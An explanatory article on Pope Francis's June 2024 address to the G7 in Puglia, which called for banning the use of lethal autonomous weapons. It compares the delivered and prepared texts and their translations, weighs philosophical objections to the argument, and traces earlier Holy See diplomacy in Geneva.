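# Pope Francis's 2024 G7 address on artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons

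## What Pope Francis told the G7 in June 2024

On 14 June 2024, Pope Francis addressed the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) at their summit in Borgo Egnazia, a resort in the southern Italian region of Puglia. He spoke about artificial intelligence, and his most concrete request was a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons. G7 summits began in 1975, and Francis was the first pope to attend one, according to Kirton's *The Apulia Summit's Strong Performance* (2024).

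### The summit and the invitation

The G7 is an informal forum with no founding treaty. It brings together the heads of state or government of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. One member presides each year and chooses the guests. Italy presided in 2024, so its prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, chaired the summit.

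Meloni announced the pope's participation on 26 April, in a statement that appears in the Italian Government's *G7* (2024). She described AI as what many consider "the greatest anthropological challenge of our time". She said she wanted to keep the technology under human control and to present the other leaders with the ethical work that the Holy See had supported since 2020 through the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary statement of principles. She also said the pope's presence brought prestige to Italy.

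Francis spoke in the "outreach" session, which is open to invited countries and organisations as well as members. AI was only part of the agenda of the session, which the Italian Government's *Second day of the G7 Summit* (2024) lists as "Artificial Intelligence, Energy, Africa-Mediterranean". The guest list in Italy's G7 Presidency's *Programme and participants of the G7 Summit* (2024) included the leaders of four African countries (Kenya, Algeria, Tunisia and Mauritania), two South American ones (Brazil and Argentina), and India, Türkiye, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, along with the heads of the United Nations, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, the OECD and the African Development Bank. In *President Meloni's opening address at the working session 'Artificial Intelligence, Energy, Africa-Mediterranean'* (2024), Meloni introduced Francis and President Mohamed Ould Ghazouani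 of Mauritania, who then chaired the African Union, as the two keynote speakers. ANSA (2024) reported that when Francis had finished, she thanked him for being willing to stay and listen to the others, and then asked the press to leave. The leaders therefore discussed his speech in private.

The presidency listed Francis under "Nations and International organizations", as the representative of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church. The Holy See is a subject of international law distinct from the territory of Vatican City, so it can exchange ambassadors and join treaties. As a United Nations observer, it can speak but not vote in the General Assembly. It is a party to the main treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, but Francis had no part in adopting the G7's conclusions at Borgo Egnazia because only G7 members adopt them. The opening of the leaders' joint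 statement, in the G7 Research Group's *G7 Meeting with Outreach Countries and International Organizations* (2024), names all ten guest countries and all five organisations, but not the Holy See.

### The terms of the weapons debate

A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States have not agreed on a legal definition. The term covers a drone that searches an area and picks its own target, but normally not a missile that flies to a target an officer has picked. Governments differ on how to classify many systems that fall between these two.

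Much of the debate is about *meaningful human control*, the standard that a person must have real understanding of, and influence over, each use of force. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude operators who approve whatever appears on a screen without the time or information to judge it. How much understanding is enough remains an open question.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to these weapons, whatever states decide about new rules. It obliges those who fight to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep civilian harm proportionate to the military advantage they expect. The forum for new rules is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 states parties in 2026, including the Holy See. Its members regulate particular kinds of weapon by adding protocols to the treaty. They act by consensus, so in practice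 one determined state can block a decision. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called that November's CCW review conference "the clearest path available" towards negotiating a binding instrument (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*).

Francis spoke about autonomous weapons and human control. He did not mention humanitarian law or the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and he did not ask for a treaty by name.

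### The address and its passage on weapons

Francis began by calling AI a product of the creativity that God gave human beings, and a tool both exciting and fearsome. He said it might open knowledge to everyone, speed up science and take over exhausting work, but might also deepen injustice between rich and poor nations and between social classes. The rest of the address depends on his distinction between choosing and deciding. A machine makes a technical choice among possibilities, using set criteria or statistical inference, but a human being can also decide, and Francis said decisions must stay with people. After the passage on weapons, he argued that no innovation is neutral, because every technology shapes how power is distributed among people and carries the worldview of its makers. He welcomed the Rome Call. He warned that AI could strengthen what he calls the technocratic paradigm,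 a way of thinking that treats technical power and efficiency as the measure of everything. He proposed politics as the remedy, saying that everyone should use AI well but that politicians must create the conditions that make good use possible.

The weapons passage is three sentences long in the official English text, published in the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024). Francis said that, given the tragedy of armed conflict, it is urgent to reconsider the development and use of "so-called 'lethal autonomous weapons'" and "ultimately ban their use". He said this begins with an effective and concrete commitment "to introduce ever greater and proper human control". Most news reports quoted the final sentence, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

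The passage is less sweeping than its last sentence suggests. Francis asked states to reconsider both the development and use of these weapons, but he called for a ban only on their use. A government could build and stockpile them without breaching that ban, as long as it never used them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by comparison, also forbids development, production and stockpiling. Francis did not ask for an immediate ban either. He asked states to start by increasing human control, which can be read in two ways. More human control makes a weapon less autonomous, so this first step may simply lead to the ban. But a government could also stop there and say it was doing what the pope had asked. Francis did not say how much control would be enough, or by when.

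### The long version and the short one

Before he began, Francis told the leaders, "I have two versions here, the long one and the short one," and said he would read only the short one. The session had time limits for speakers, so he read part of a five-page speech and the full text went into the official record, according to Catholic News Service's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024).

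The Vatican published both texts the same day, in the Holy See Press Office's *Partecipazione del Santo Padre Francesco al G7 a Borgo Egnazia* (2024). The prepared text comes first, in Italian and seven translations. The delivered text fills the last four pages, in Italian only, and is labelled "working transcript". It preserves a slip of the tongue, in which Francis said "democratic paradigm" when he meant "technocratic". The official English version is therefore a translation of the prepared speech, which Francis did not deliver in that form.

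The weapons passage is word for word the same in the two Italian texts, and so is the sentence just before it, in which Francis tied human dignity to human control over the choices of AI programs. Most of what he cut was the explanation around the weapons passage.

The first passage Francis left out of his prepared text when he spoke to the G7 was a comparison between AI and a knife. In the text, he recalled that our ancestors sharpened flint into knives and used them both to cut hides for clothing and to kill each other. He wrote that a knife is under the control of the person holding it, whereas AI can adapt to its task on its own and, if its designers so intend, make choices independently of any person. In the speech he still called AI a tool *sui generis*, of its own kind, but without the comparison that shows why.

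He also left out the remark on practical wisdom. The long text describes a decision as more strategic than a choice and as requiring practical evaluation, and connects it with *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' word for wisdom in action. It adds that people who govern often have to make decisions that affect many others, a point that would have suited this audience. Without this passage, the leaders heard very little to support the distinction between choice and decision. Francis told them that human beings are capable of deciding "in their hearts" and went straight to the conclusion that decisions must remain with humans.

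The largest cut was the whole section on how AI works. The section described AI as a chain of algebraic operations on categories of data, which can examine only what someone has first put into numbers. It said that generative AI is really "reinforcing", since it rearranges existing content and develops no new ideas. Its main example was the software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. Such a program predicts reoffending from data that can include ethnic origin and credit rating, and an old unpaid parking fine may count against the prisoner. Francis worried that a machine would in effect make the final decision about a person's future, although people change and can surprise us. Without this example, weapons were the only specific case left in the speech of a machine making a choice that belongs to a person, which made them more prominent than they are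 in the long text.

One smaller omission from the speech as delivered bears directly on the ban. In the prepared text, straight after the weapons passage, Francis warns that neither the users nor the programmers of advanced AI will fully control whether it is put to good use. The leaders did not hear this warning, which fits awkwardly with his demand for greater human control.

Journalists working from the long text sometimes reported that Francis had said things that appeared only in the written version. Catholic News Service wrote "his text said" for the material on education. But it presented the first direct quotation in its article, a sentence about making AI a "bulwark" against the technocratic paradigm, as something he said in his address, though the sentence is not in the transcript.

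Francis also added to the prepared text. Where it calls for "political action", he said "your action, political action", turning a general remark into a request to the people in front of him. While quoting a passage from his 2015 encyclical *Laudato si'* about a kind of progress that need not stop human creativity, he inserted "nor artificial intelligence". This addition makes it hard to read the speech as a call to halt AI.

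In an aside, Francis recommended a novel to the heads of government. He said there is always a temptation to make everything uniform, and that it reminded him of *Lord of the World*, an English novel that shows a future without politics. Robert Hugh Benson, a Catholic priest, published it in 1907. "It's good to read it, it's interesting," Francis said. The aside was part of his defence of politics and did not concern weapons.

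### The exact words, in Italian and in English

The sentence about machines and killing circulates in several forms. The official English version ends with "the life of a human being". Versions that end with "human life" or "a human life" are paraphrases, and some change the meaning more than others. The National Catholic Register's *Pope Francis Tells AI Leaders*, about a later message from Francis to a conference in Hiroshima, has the headline "No Machine Should Ever Choose to Take Human Life". This wording puts less stress on the individual person but otherwise changes little.

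Dropping the verb "choose" distorts Francis's meaning more. The headline in *The Pope at the G7* (Barone and Gagliardi, 2024) is that no machine "should be able to take human life", and ANSA's *Pope says no machine can take human life* (2024) has a similar title. Taken literally, both wordings would rule out even a guided missile whose target an officer had selected. Francis's sentence was about who makes the choice, so it does not apply to that missile.

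In Italian, Francis said, "Nessuna macchina dovrebbe mai scegliere *se* togliere la vita ad un essere umano" ("No machine should ever choose *whether* to take a human being's life"). The official English omits "whether". The English wording rules out a machine's choosing to kill, while the Italian rules out letting the machine decide at all, even if it decides to hold fire. If a drone examines ten people and attacks one of them, the English objection applies to one choice and the Italian to all ten. The Italian also fits better with the rest of the speech, where Francis's complaint is that people would come to depend on the choices of machines, good or bad. The French, Spanish and Portuguese translations also omit "whether", so the omission was probably made for smoother phrasing rather than for policy reasons.

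The same explanation does not work for "proper human control". Francis used the adjective *significativo* twice, once for control over AI programs in general and once for control over weapons. The French, Spanish and Portuguese translators all kept it. Its usual English equivalent is "meaningful", and "meaningful human control" is the established phrase in the weapons debate, but the official English has "proper" in both places. A diplomat who reads only the English could miss that the pope was using the debate's own vocabulary. "Proper" is also an easier standard to meet, because any government can call its own procedures proper. The bulletin does not explain the choice, and since the Italian is the original, the English wording is not good evidence of a change of position.

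The official English version also adds "ultimately". In Italian, Francis called for rethinking the weapons *per bandirne l'uso*, in order to ban their use, "starting already" with more human control. The ban is the purpose of the rethinking, and the work towards it begins now. The official English splits this into two sentences and puts the ban at the end of a process of unstated length, which makes the request less urgent. ANSA's English story, timestamped 15:22, less than half an hour after the session opened, stayed closer to the Italian despite its loose headline. It includes both "in order to ban their use" and "meaningful human control".

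## The argument that machines must not choose to kill, and the objections to it

### The steps of the argument

The reasoning behind Francis's sentence on weapons is mostly in the full text that the Holy See Press Office published, not in the short version he read out. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI is a tool, but a tool of its own kind, because it can make choices independently of the person who uses it.
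2. A machine's choice is technical: it selects among possibilities by set criteria or by statistical inference. A person can also decide, which takes practical wisdom.
3. Human dignity depends on people keeping the decisions that shape human lives.
4. Whether to kill someone is the gravest of these decisions.
5. Therefore no machine should ever choose whether to take a human being's life.

Francis did not state the fourth step. He moved from human dignity to weapons with the words "Precisely in this regard, allow me to insist", which suggests that he saw killing as the clearest case of a decision that people must make themselves. Tulloch's report for the Vatican's news service, *Pope to G7*, likewise presents the weapons ban as an example of the general principle.

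Most of the argument depends on the difference between choosing and deciding. A navigation app chooses the fastest route to a hospital, but the driver decides whether to stop on the way for an injured stranger. Francis calls a decision more strategic than a choice, which is not very clear, but his mention of *phronesis* helps more. In Aristotle's ethics, this is the ability to see what a particular situation calls for when no general rule settles the matter. People acquire it through experience, and it involves wanting the right things as well as calculating well. The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser take a similar view of weapons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (Robillard 2017) summarises their claims that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a code and that autonomous weapons cannot act for the right reasons.

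People who build these weapons can agree that machines only choose. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who defends research on such weapons, uses "autonomy" to mean the ability to pick out and attack a target without further human intervention, not free will or moral agency.

The step about dignity is less secure. Francis warned against taking away people's ability "to make decisions about themselves and their lives". But a man in the sights of a weapon has already lost that ability, whether a soldier or a computer is aiming. If the computer wrongs him more, the reason must lie in how others decide about him, and Francis did not give that reason. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, offers one in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017). He argues that a person selected by an algorithm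 becomes an object to destroy and cannot appeal to his enemy's humanity, even in vain, because there is a machine on the other side. Heyns thinks the people in whose name the weapon kills also lose something, because they no longer make the moral choice themselves.

Francis was joining an established line of thought. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, names the philosopher Peter Asaro and Human Rights Watch among those who make the argument from human dignity. Sharkey's *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018) notes that the argument also has critics. Heyns reports a common objection that the victim is equally dead whether a human or a machine made the decision.

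### Predicting reoffending and selecting targets

Francis's example of a machine's choice was software that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend. The program places the prisoner in predetermined categories, such as type of offence, behaviour in prison and psychological assessment, and Francis objected that prejudices in the categories carry over into the prediction. He wrote that people tend to credit the results of calculation with "unquestionable certainty". A judge who does so still signs the order but leaves the decision to the machine.

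A targeting system could work in much the same way. Suppose the software in a drone scores every man in a town on how likely he is to be a fighter, based on his age, what he carries, where he goes and whose phone has been near his. The drone then attacks anyone above a set score. Human Rights Watch objects that autonomous weapons reduce people to data points, and that developers' biases can enter through their choice of training data. A driver who delivers bread every morning to a house that militia members use may score like a militia courier. A man who has just dropped his rifle and walked away has changed, as Francis said people do, but his score may still rest on data collected before he did so. An officer who approves strikes from a list of scores is in the same position as the judge.

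Even a system that is 99 per cent accurate can do badly at telling fighters from civilians. If one man in a hundred is a fighter and the software classifies 99 per cent of each group correctly, then among 10,000 men it will mark 99 of the 100 fighters for attack, along with 99 of the 9,900 civilians. Half the people it marks are civilians. A human observer with the same error rate would do no better, so this is not an argument against machines in particular.

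The comparison with the prisoner is imperfect because a court has to consider the individual, while the law of war lets soldiers attack people based on the group they belong to. As Heyns notes, commanders may target people by status or conduct and need not show that a particular person poses an immediate threat. A conscript asleep in his barracks is a lawful target, and nobody has to ask whether he might surprise us. When applied to enemy soldiers, Francis's complaint about judging people by category is therefore a complaint about war itself. It is strongest where someone's status is in doubt.

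For lawful targets, Heyns makes a better comparison with laws that impose the death penalty on everyone who meets certain criteria. Many lawyers think these laws violate the right to life even when the defendant is guilty, because the legislature has decided in advance and no judge considers whether this particular person has to die. Whoever programs or activates an autonomous weapon also makes the decision to kill in advance and in the abstract.

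### Whether the commander has already decided

If machines only choose, it seems that some person must have decided, since somebody wrote the targeting criteria and somebody launched the weapon. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) describes autonomous weapons as carrying out targeting decisions that their programmers made. In that case, people have not handed any decision to machines, and Francis's distinction between choosing and deciding gives him no reason to single these weapons out.

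The philosopher Michael Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, argues that a weapon either is a moral agent or is not. If it is not, responsibility for a wrongful killing falls on the people who programmed and deployed it, according to what they knew or should have known and whether they could have acted otherwise. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, like any other equipment failure. If the weapon is an agent, it bears responsibility itself, but it may also have rights, and sending it to fight our wars could wrong it. Robillard finds it incoherent to hold that a machine makes genuine decisions for which nobody, including the machine, is responsible. He also thinks the idea is dangerous because it lets designers and officers avoid examining their own part in a death.

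His main opponent is the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow, who in *Killer Robots* (2007) imagines an aircraft whose AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks who could be put on trial. The programmers may have warned buyers that the system could attack the wrong people, and the more it learns from experience, the less they can predict what it will do. The commander accepted a risk, as he does with artillery that may land off target, but the aircraft, unlike a shell, chose its target. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. So either nobody answers for the deaths, or an officer is unfairly blamed for something he did not control. Sparrow thinks we owe it even to our enemies that someone can answer for killing them, and that otherwise we treat them "like vermin".

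Sparrow's best reply to a dilemma like Robillard's is his comparison with child soldiers. A child with a rifle acts on his own aims and his commander does not fully control him, yet the child is not fully responsible either. Robillard's two options leave out this middle ground. But the comparison also helps Robillard, because when a child soldier shoots a villager, we can still blame the man who gave the child the rifle.

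Francis has an answer to the objection. The commander decided to launch the weapon, but nobody decided to kill the particular villager who died. Heyns takes from Asaro the related argument that people have no authority to use lethal force without applying their minds to it, so they have no such authority to hand over to a machine. Francis also remarks that neither users nor programmers will fully control advanced AI, which puts him closer to Sparrow than to Robillard.

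The answer has a limit, because an artillery officer does not know exactly whom he will kill either, and Francis did not ask for a ban on artillery. The difference is one of degree and depends on how large an area the weapon searches, for how long, and how much the officer knows about who is there. Francis did not say where he would draw the line. Heyns does not insist that a person approve every shot. He accepts that an officer who sends a weapon into an area without civilians has made the relevant decision himself.

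The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* questions a different part of Sparrow's case, arguing that useful military robots would have to respond appropriately to blame. Such a robot might well behave better next time, but Sparrow was asking what would satisfy a grieving relative that someone had been punished for the death, and a corrected robot would hardly do that.

### Whether a machine could fight more lawfully than a soldier

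In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin starts from how soldiers behave, citing a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent reported mistreating noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. High levels of anger nearly doubled the likelihood of mistreatment.

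Arkin argues that a robot need not be angry or afraid, and need not shoot first to protect itself. It could combine information from more sensors than a soldier can follow. Engineers could also design it without the human tendency to fit new information to existing expectations, which may have contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin says the test for accepting such weapons should be whether they outperform soldiers in avoiding civilian casualties.

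These were hopes, and Arkin listed "daunting problems" that remained, including telling combatants from civilians and making clear who is responsible. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) is more confident. He says it is only a matter of time before autonomous weapons comply with humanitarian law better than soldiers do, and he accuses critics of comparing machines with an ideal soldier who does not exist. Schwarz and Renic criticised his approach in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025). Heller replied in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) that the question is empirical and the answer will depend on the combat situation. Even that may be too simple. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that nobody can compare machine and human reliability directly, because so much depends on who is using a system and where. Still,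 it would be unwise to base a permanent ban on the hope that machines will stay worse than soldiers.

In Francis's view, anyone making an ethical decision has to weigh values and duties as well as results, whereas Arkin's test counts only results. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey study in nine countries, draws a similar distinction between opposition to autonomous weapons on principle and opposition that depends on consequences such as civilian harm. To measure opposition on principle, the researchers asked whether people agreed with three statements. One of them, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, is very close to Francis's own sentence.

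Heyns says openly that he would reject fully autonomous weapons on principle even if they could save many lives. Francis did not mention this consequence of the position. If robots patrolling a province would kill ten civilians in a year and soldiers would kill thirty, anyone defending the ban would have to justify the twenty additional deaths.

Heyns's explanation is partly about mercy. A soldier who may lawfully shoot can still choose not to, which adds a barrier to killing beyond the law itself. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler could have shot down a damaged Allied bomber but escorted it to safety. A robot set to use all the force the law allows would have fired. But people who are free to hold back can also use more force than the law allows, and Arkin's figures suggest that they often do, so mercy alone cannot support the argument.

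Part of the conflict goes away if the machine advises and a person decides. Software that is better than a soldier at spotting civilians can warn him not to shoot. The conflict remains when combat is too fast for a person to follow, or when the enemy has cut the link between weapon and operator. Sparrow expected both problems to push armies towards removing the human altogether.

### Soldiers who kill without reflection

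A sceptic might say that Francis idealises how humans decide to kill. A frightened nineteen-year-old who fires at a movement in a doorway is not exercising *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. Heller points to decades of psychological research on how bias, emotion and physical limits distort decisions, especially in danger. If dignity required someone to weigh each death, the argument would also condemn much of the ordinary killing that soldiers do in war.

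Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War, which found that only 15 per cent had fired at enemy positions, although 80 per cent had had the opportunity. Historians have disputed this finding. If it is even roughly right, many soldiers are reluctant to kill even when they are allowed to. Arkin discusses this reluctance among human failings on the battlefield, but on Heyns's view it is the restraint we would lose if machines chose whom to kill.

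The better reply is that the frightened soldier could have reflected, so he can answer for not having done so. A court can ask him why he fired and can convict him. This reply makes the argument depend on whether anyone is answerable for the death, rather than on the killer's state of mind when he fired, so Sparrow's point about responsibility supports the ban better than dignity does by itself.

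It also sets a higher standard for "human control". An operator who approves one target after another, with a few seconds for each, deliberates no more than the soldier at the doorway. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as the people they kill, because authorisation and routine wear down moral restraint. Including a person achieves little unless that person has the time and information to refuse.

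### Weapons that fire at missiles

Some warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile without waiting for an order, because the crew would have no time to give one. Whether Francis's argument applies to these guns depends on which of his sentences one takes as the rule. He wrote that decision-making must always stay with the human person, even in its "dramatic and urgent aspects", which seems to allow no exception when time is short. But his sentence about weapons concerns only the taking of human life, and a missile has nobody in it. Heyns also limits his argument to force against people.

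The narrower reading is more sensible, and it permits missile defence, but it does not settle similar cases, and Francis left these questions open. A gun that protects a ship may fire at an aircraft with a pilot in it, and a weapon that targets tanks will kill their crews. Calling a weapon defensive does not help much either, since the crew of the *Vincennes* believed they were defending their ship.

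### Two weak points in the text

Early in the text Francis wrote that, as with every tool, the benefits or harm of AI "will depend on its use". Later he wrote that "no innovation is neutral". The two statements conflict as they stand, because a technology whose harm depended only on its use would be neutral until someone used it. They are easier to reconcile if a design makes some uses easy and others hard, while people still choose among them. A weapon that finds its own targets makes it easy to kill people whom nobody has considered, even if a careful commander never uses it that way.

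The case for a ban requires the later statement, because if everything depended on use, states could punish the bad uses and allow the weapon itself, as they do with rifles. Francis asked for a ban only on use, which falls between the two positions.

The other weak point is his account of AI as a chain of algebraic operations. His example was a rule that multiplies X by Y if X is greater and otherwise divides X by Y. This is a fair description of a program with hand-written rules, but it fits current systems less well because their behaviour comes mostly from numerical weights adjusted during training. Francis did acknowledge that programmers often cannot tell how an algorithm reached its result.

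Francis's claim that generative AI "does not develop new analyses or concepts" is wrong. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. The conjecture had stood for eighty years, so the model had no existing disproof to rearrange. The claim is also in tension with Francis's own hope, early in the address, that AI could bring "the exponential advancement of scientific research".

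This mistake does not undermine the argument about weapons. If a targeting system invented tactics that no general had ever thought of, a court still could not meaningfully punish it, and it still could not answer to the families of the dead. Sparrow argued in 2007 that a machine might make exceedingly complex battlefield decisions in a fraction of a second, with more expertise than any human being, and still not be something we could hold responsible. Francis's argument depends on the premise that the machine bears no moral responsibility, and a machine's skill at geometry is not evidence against that premise.

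His remark that a machine cannot take into account people's capacity to surprise us is easier to challenge, because it is a claim about what machines can do. Engineers may build systems that account for this capacity better than a tired judge does. Anyone who bases the ban on this claim will have to defend the claim again with each new system.

### The technocratic paradigm and the call for politics

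Francis ended by placing these problems within what he called the technocratic paradigm, which he had discussed at length in *Laudato si'*. He worried that people who rely on a powerful technique come to see only what the technique can handle. He wrote that AI might limit our view of the world to "realities expressible in numbers", shut out other forms of truth and impose uniform models on different cultures. A judge who relies on the software may see a credit rating but miss remorse, which does not fit easily into a database.

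The weapons debate contains an example that Francis did not use. If the test for a weapon is whether it kills fewer civilians than soldiers would, every wrongful death looks like an engineering fault to be fixed with a better sensor, although whether anyone should have let the machine choose cannot be settled by performance figures. Heyns warned that in a world that trusts algorithms, people may respond to battlefield errors by calling for technical improvements instead of holding someone accountable.

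This helps explain why Francis gave the main task to politics rather than to engineers. He did support "algor-ethics", the building of ethical principles into algorithms, and he thought that people who disagree about values could still find shared principles. But quoting his 2020 encyclical *Fratelli tutti*, he conceded that many people find politics distasteful, asked whether the world can function without it, and answered, "No! Politics is necessary!"

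Sparrow gives a further reason, which Francis did not mention. Weapons that wait for human approval may lose to weapons that do not, so once one country removes the human, others have a strong incentive to follow. A government that keeps people in control therefore needs other governments to do the same, which only an agreement can arrange. Francis's own reason draws on *phronesis*. He used governing, where a few people must decide for many, as his example when explaining what a decision is. Whether machines may select human targets is such a decision, and he was addressing the leaders responsible for making it.

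## Vatican teaching on AI and weapons before and after the speech

The address drew on two earlier Vatican efforts. Vatican diplomats in Geneva had been objecting to autonomous weapons since 2013, and since 2020 the Vatican had been asking technology companies to sign up to ethical principles for AI. For several years the two efforts were largely separate.

### The Rome Call and algor-ethics

The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body known mainly for its work on medical ethics, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics on 28 February 2020. Its president, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, signed it with Brad Smith of Microsoft, John Kelly of IBM, Qu Dongyu of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Paola Pisano, then Italy's minister for innovation. The document is a few pages long and sets out six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security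 and privacy. Transparency means roughly that people should be able to explain what an AI system does, and inclusion that everyone should be able to benefit from it.

The Rome Call requires little of the companies that sign it. It provides for no inspections, deadlines or penalties, and its principles are broad enough that two signatories could disagree about whether a product complies. It singles out facial recognition as a technology that may need regulation, but it does not mention weapons. The year after it signed, Microsoft won a large US Army contract for combat headsets, which nothing in the text prohibited. Engineers could make a system that selects people to kill explainable, unbiased, reliable and secure, which would satisfy most of the six principles, and inclusion is the only one they would struggle to meet.

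Jewish and Muslim leaders joined the Rome Call's signatories in January 2023, followed by the technology company Cisco and the Archbishop of Canterbury in April 2024. Representatives of several Asian religions signed in July 2024 at a conference in Hiroshima. Francis sent the conference a message repeating his appeal for a ban on autonomous weapons, a subject the Rome Call's text did not cover.

The Rome Call also promotes "algor-ethics", a term Francis used in his G7 speech. The Franciscan friar Paolo Benanti had already used its Italian form, *algoretica*, in the subtitle of a 2018 book. Benanti teaches at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. He advised Francis on AI, worked on the Rome Call, and later became scientific director of the foundation that promotes it. From January 2024 he also chaired an Italian government commission on AI and journalism, so he had ties to both Francis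 and the government hosting the summit. He may well have contributed to the speech, but these posts do not show that he wrote any of it. The passage on weapons owes more to Vatican diplomats.

### The peace message of January 2024

Popes publish a message each year for the World Day of Peace on 1 January. Francis devoted the 2024 message to AI and cited it repeatedly in his G7 speech. In the message, he had already raised his worry about software that predicts reoffending, along with similar worries about mortgages, job applications and asylum claims. He wrote that algorithms must not push aside compassion, mercy and forgiveness, or take away a person's chance to leave the past behind.

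He also asked governments to adopt "a binding international treaty" on the development and use of all AI, not only weapons. He wanted it to encourage good practice as well as prevent harm. He did not repeat this request to the G7 six months later, although several of the governments that would have to negotiate such a treaty were present.

In the peace message's passage on weapons, Francis called for "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight" and wrote that autonomous weapons can never be morally responsible subjects. Catholic World Report's *Vatican again calls for a moratorium on killer robots* quotes the Holy See's ambassador to the UN in Geneva as saying in 2021 that the human capacity for moral judgement "is more than a complex collection of algorithms". Francis used almost the same sentence in the message, so the diplomats' language had entered his teaching on AI before he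 went to Puglia.

### From drones to a treaty

The diplomatic record begins on 14 November 2013, when Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then the Holy See's representative in Geneva, addressed the annual meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). He said the most critical problem was that pre-programmed systems cannot "make moral judgments over life and death" (Tomasi 2013, *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones*). He supported a proposal for states to start discussing the subject and asked them to treat any trend towards automated warfare "with great caution", but he did not ask for a ban.

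After one paragraph on autonomous weapons, Tomasi spoke mostly about drones flown by remote pilots. He asked who is responsible when a pilot thousands of miles away breaks the law, and whether a war with little risk on one side becomes easier to start. He cited a study in which nearly 30 per cent of drone pilots suffered burnout. He also said that people who make these decisions need training, information and "reasonable and sufficient time". This is a more practical account of human control than any Francis gave the G7, and it concerned weapons that already had a human operator.

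Tomasi (2014) recalled the 2013 statement as dealing "exclusively" with armed drones, which is nearly true. By then states had agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and he warned that this did not excuse them from discussing drones as well. His concern was reasonable, because a government can spend years debating weapons it may build while it keeps using the ones it has.

In May 2014 the Holy See took a firmer line on autonomous weapons themselves. Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi* (2014) carries a statement that such weapons have "a huge deficit" which respect for humanitarian law cannot fix on its own, and that to comply with that law they would need human qualities "that they inherently lack". The second claim is partly a prediction about engineering, and Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who hopes machines will obey the law better than soldiers do, would dispute it. The first would still stand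 even if Arkin turned out to be right. The Holy See has continued to make both claims.

The Holy See asked for a prohibition later, when the subject had been on the CCW's agenda for five years. Its representative urged the parties to make "a courageous and enlightened decision" and prohibit these weapons as they had prohibited others, according to Catholic News Agency. By 2021 the statements of the Holy See's mission in Geneva filled a book. In its editorial, Abi Ghanem and Saldi (2021), who both worked at the mission, complained that fascination with new technology has often outpaced any thought about responsibility and conscience.

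That December the CCW held its Sixth Review Conference, one of the treaty reviews its members hold about every five years. The Holy See submitted a working paper titled "Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems". The Holy See was disappointed by what *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (Zengarini, 2021) describes as minimal progress in the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that works on possible rules, and it pressed for negotiations on a legally binding instrument. In the same year Vatican diplomats proposed an international organisation for AI, which could have supervised the technology as it developed, whereas a weapons treaty usually has to wait until states agree on what to prohibit.

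In September 2023 Archbishop Paul Gallagher, in effect the Vatican's foreign minister, called at the UN in New York for talks on a binding pact on lethal autonomous weapons. He also sought "a moratorium on them pending the conclusion of negotiations", according to The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules for lethal* (2023). In March 2024 Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's observer in Geneva, again insisted on human control, according to Merlo's *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (2024).

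When Francis spoke in Puglia, his diplomats had already asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons and for a halt until states concluded one. He asked the G7 for neither, so in diplomatic terms his speech was a step back from the Holy See's position. But a papal address to heads of government drew far more attention than a statement in Geneva does, and it gave the diplomats a memorable sentence.

### The G7 sentence in Geneva

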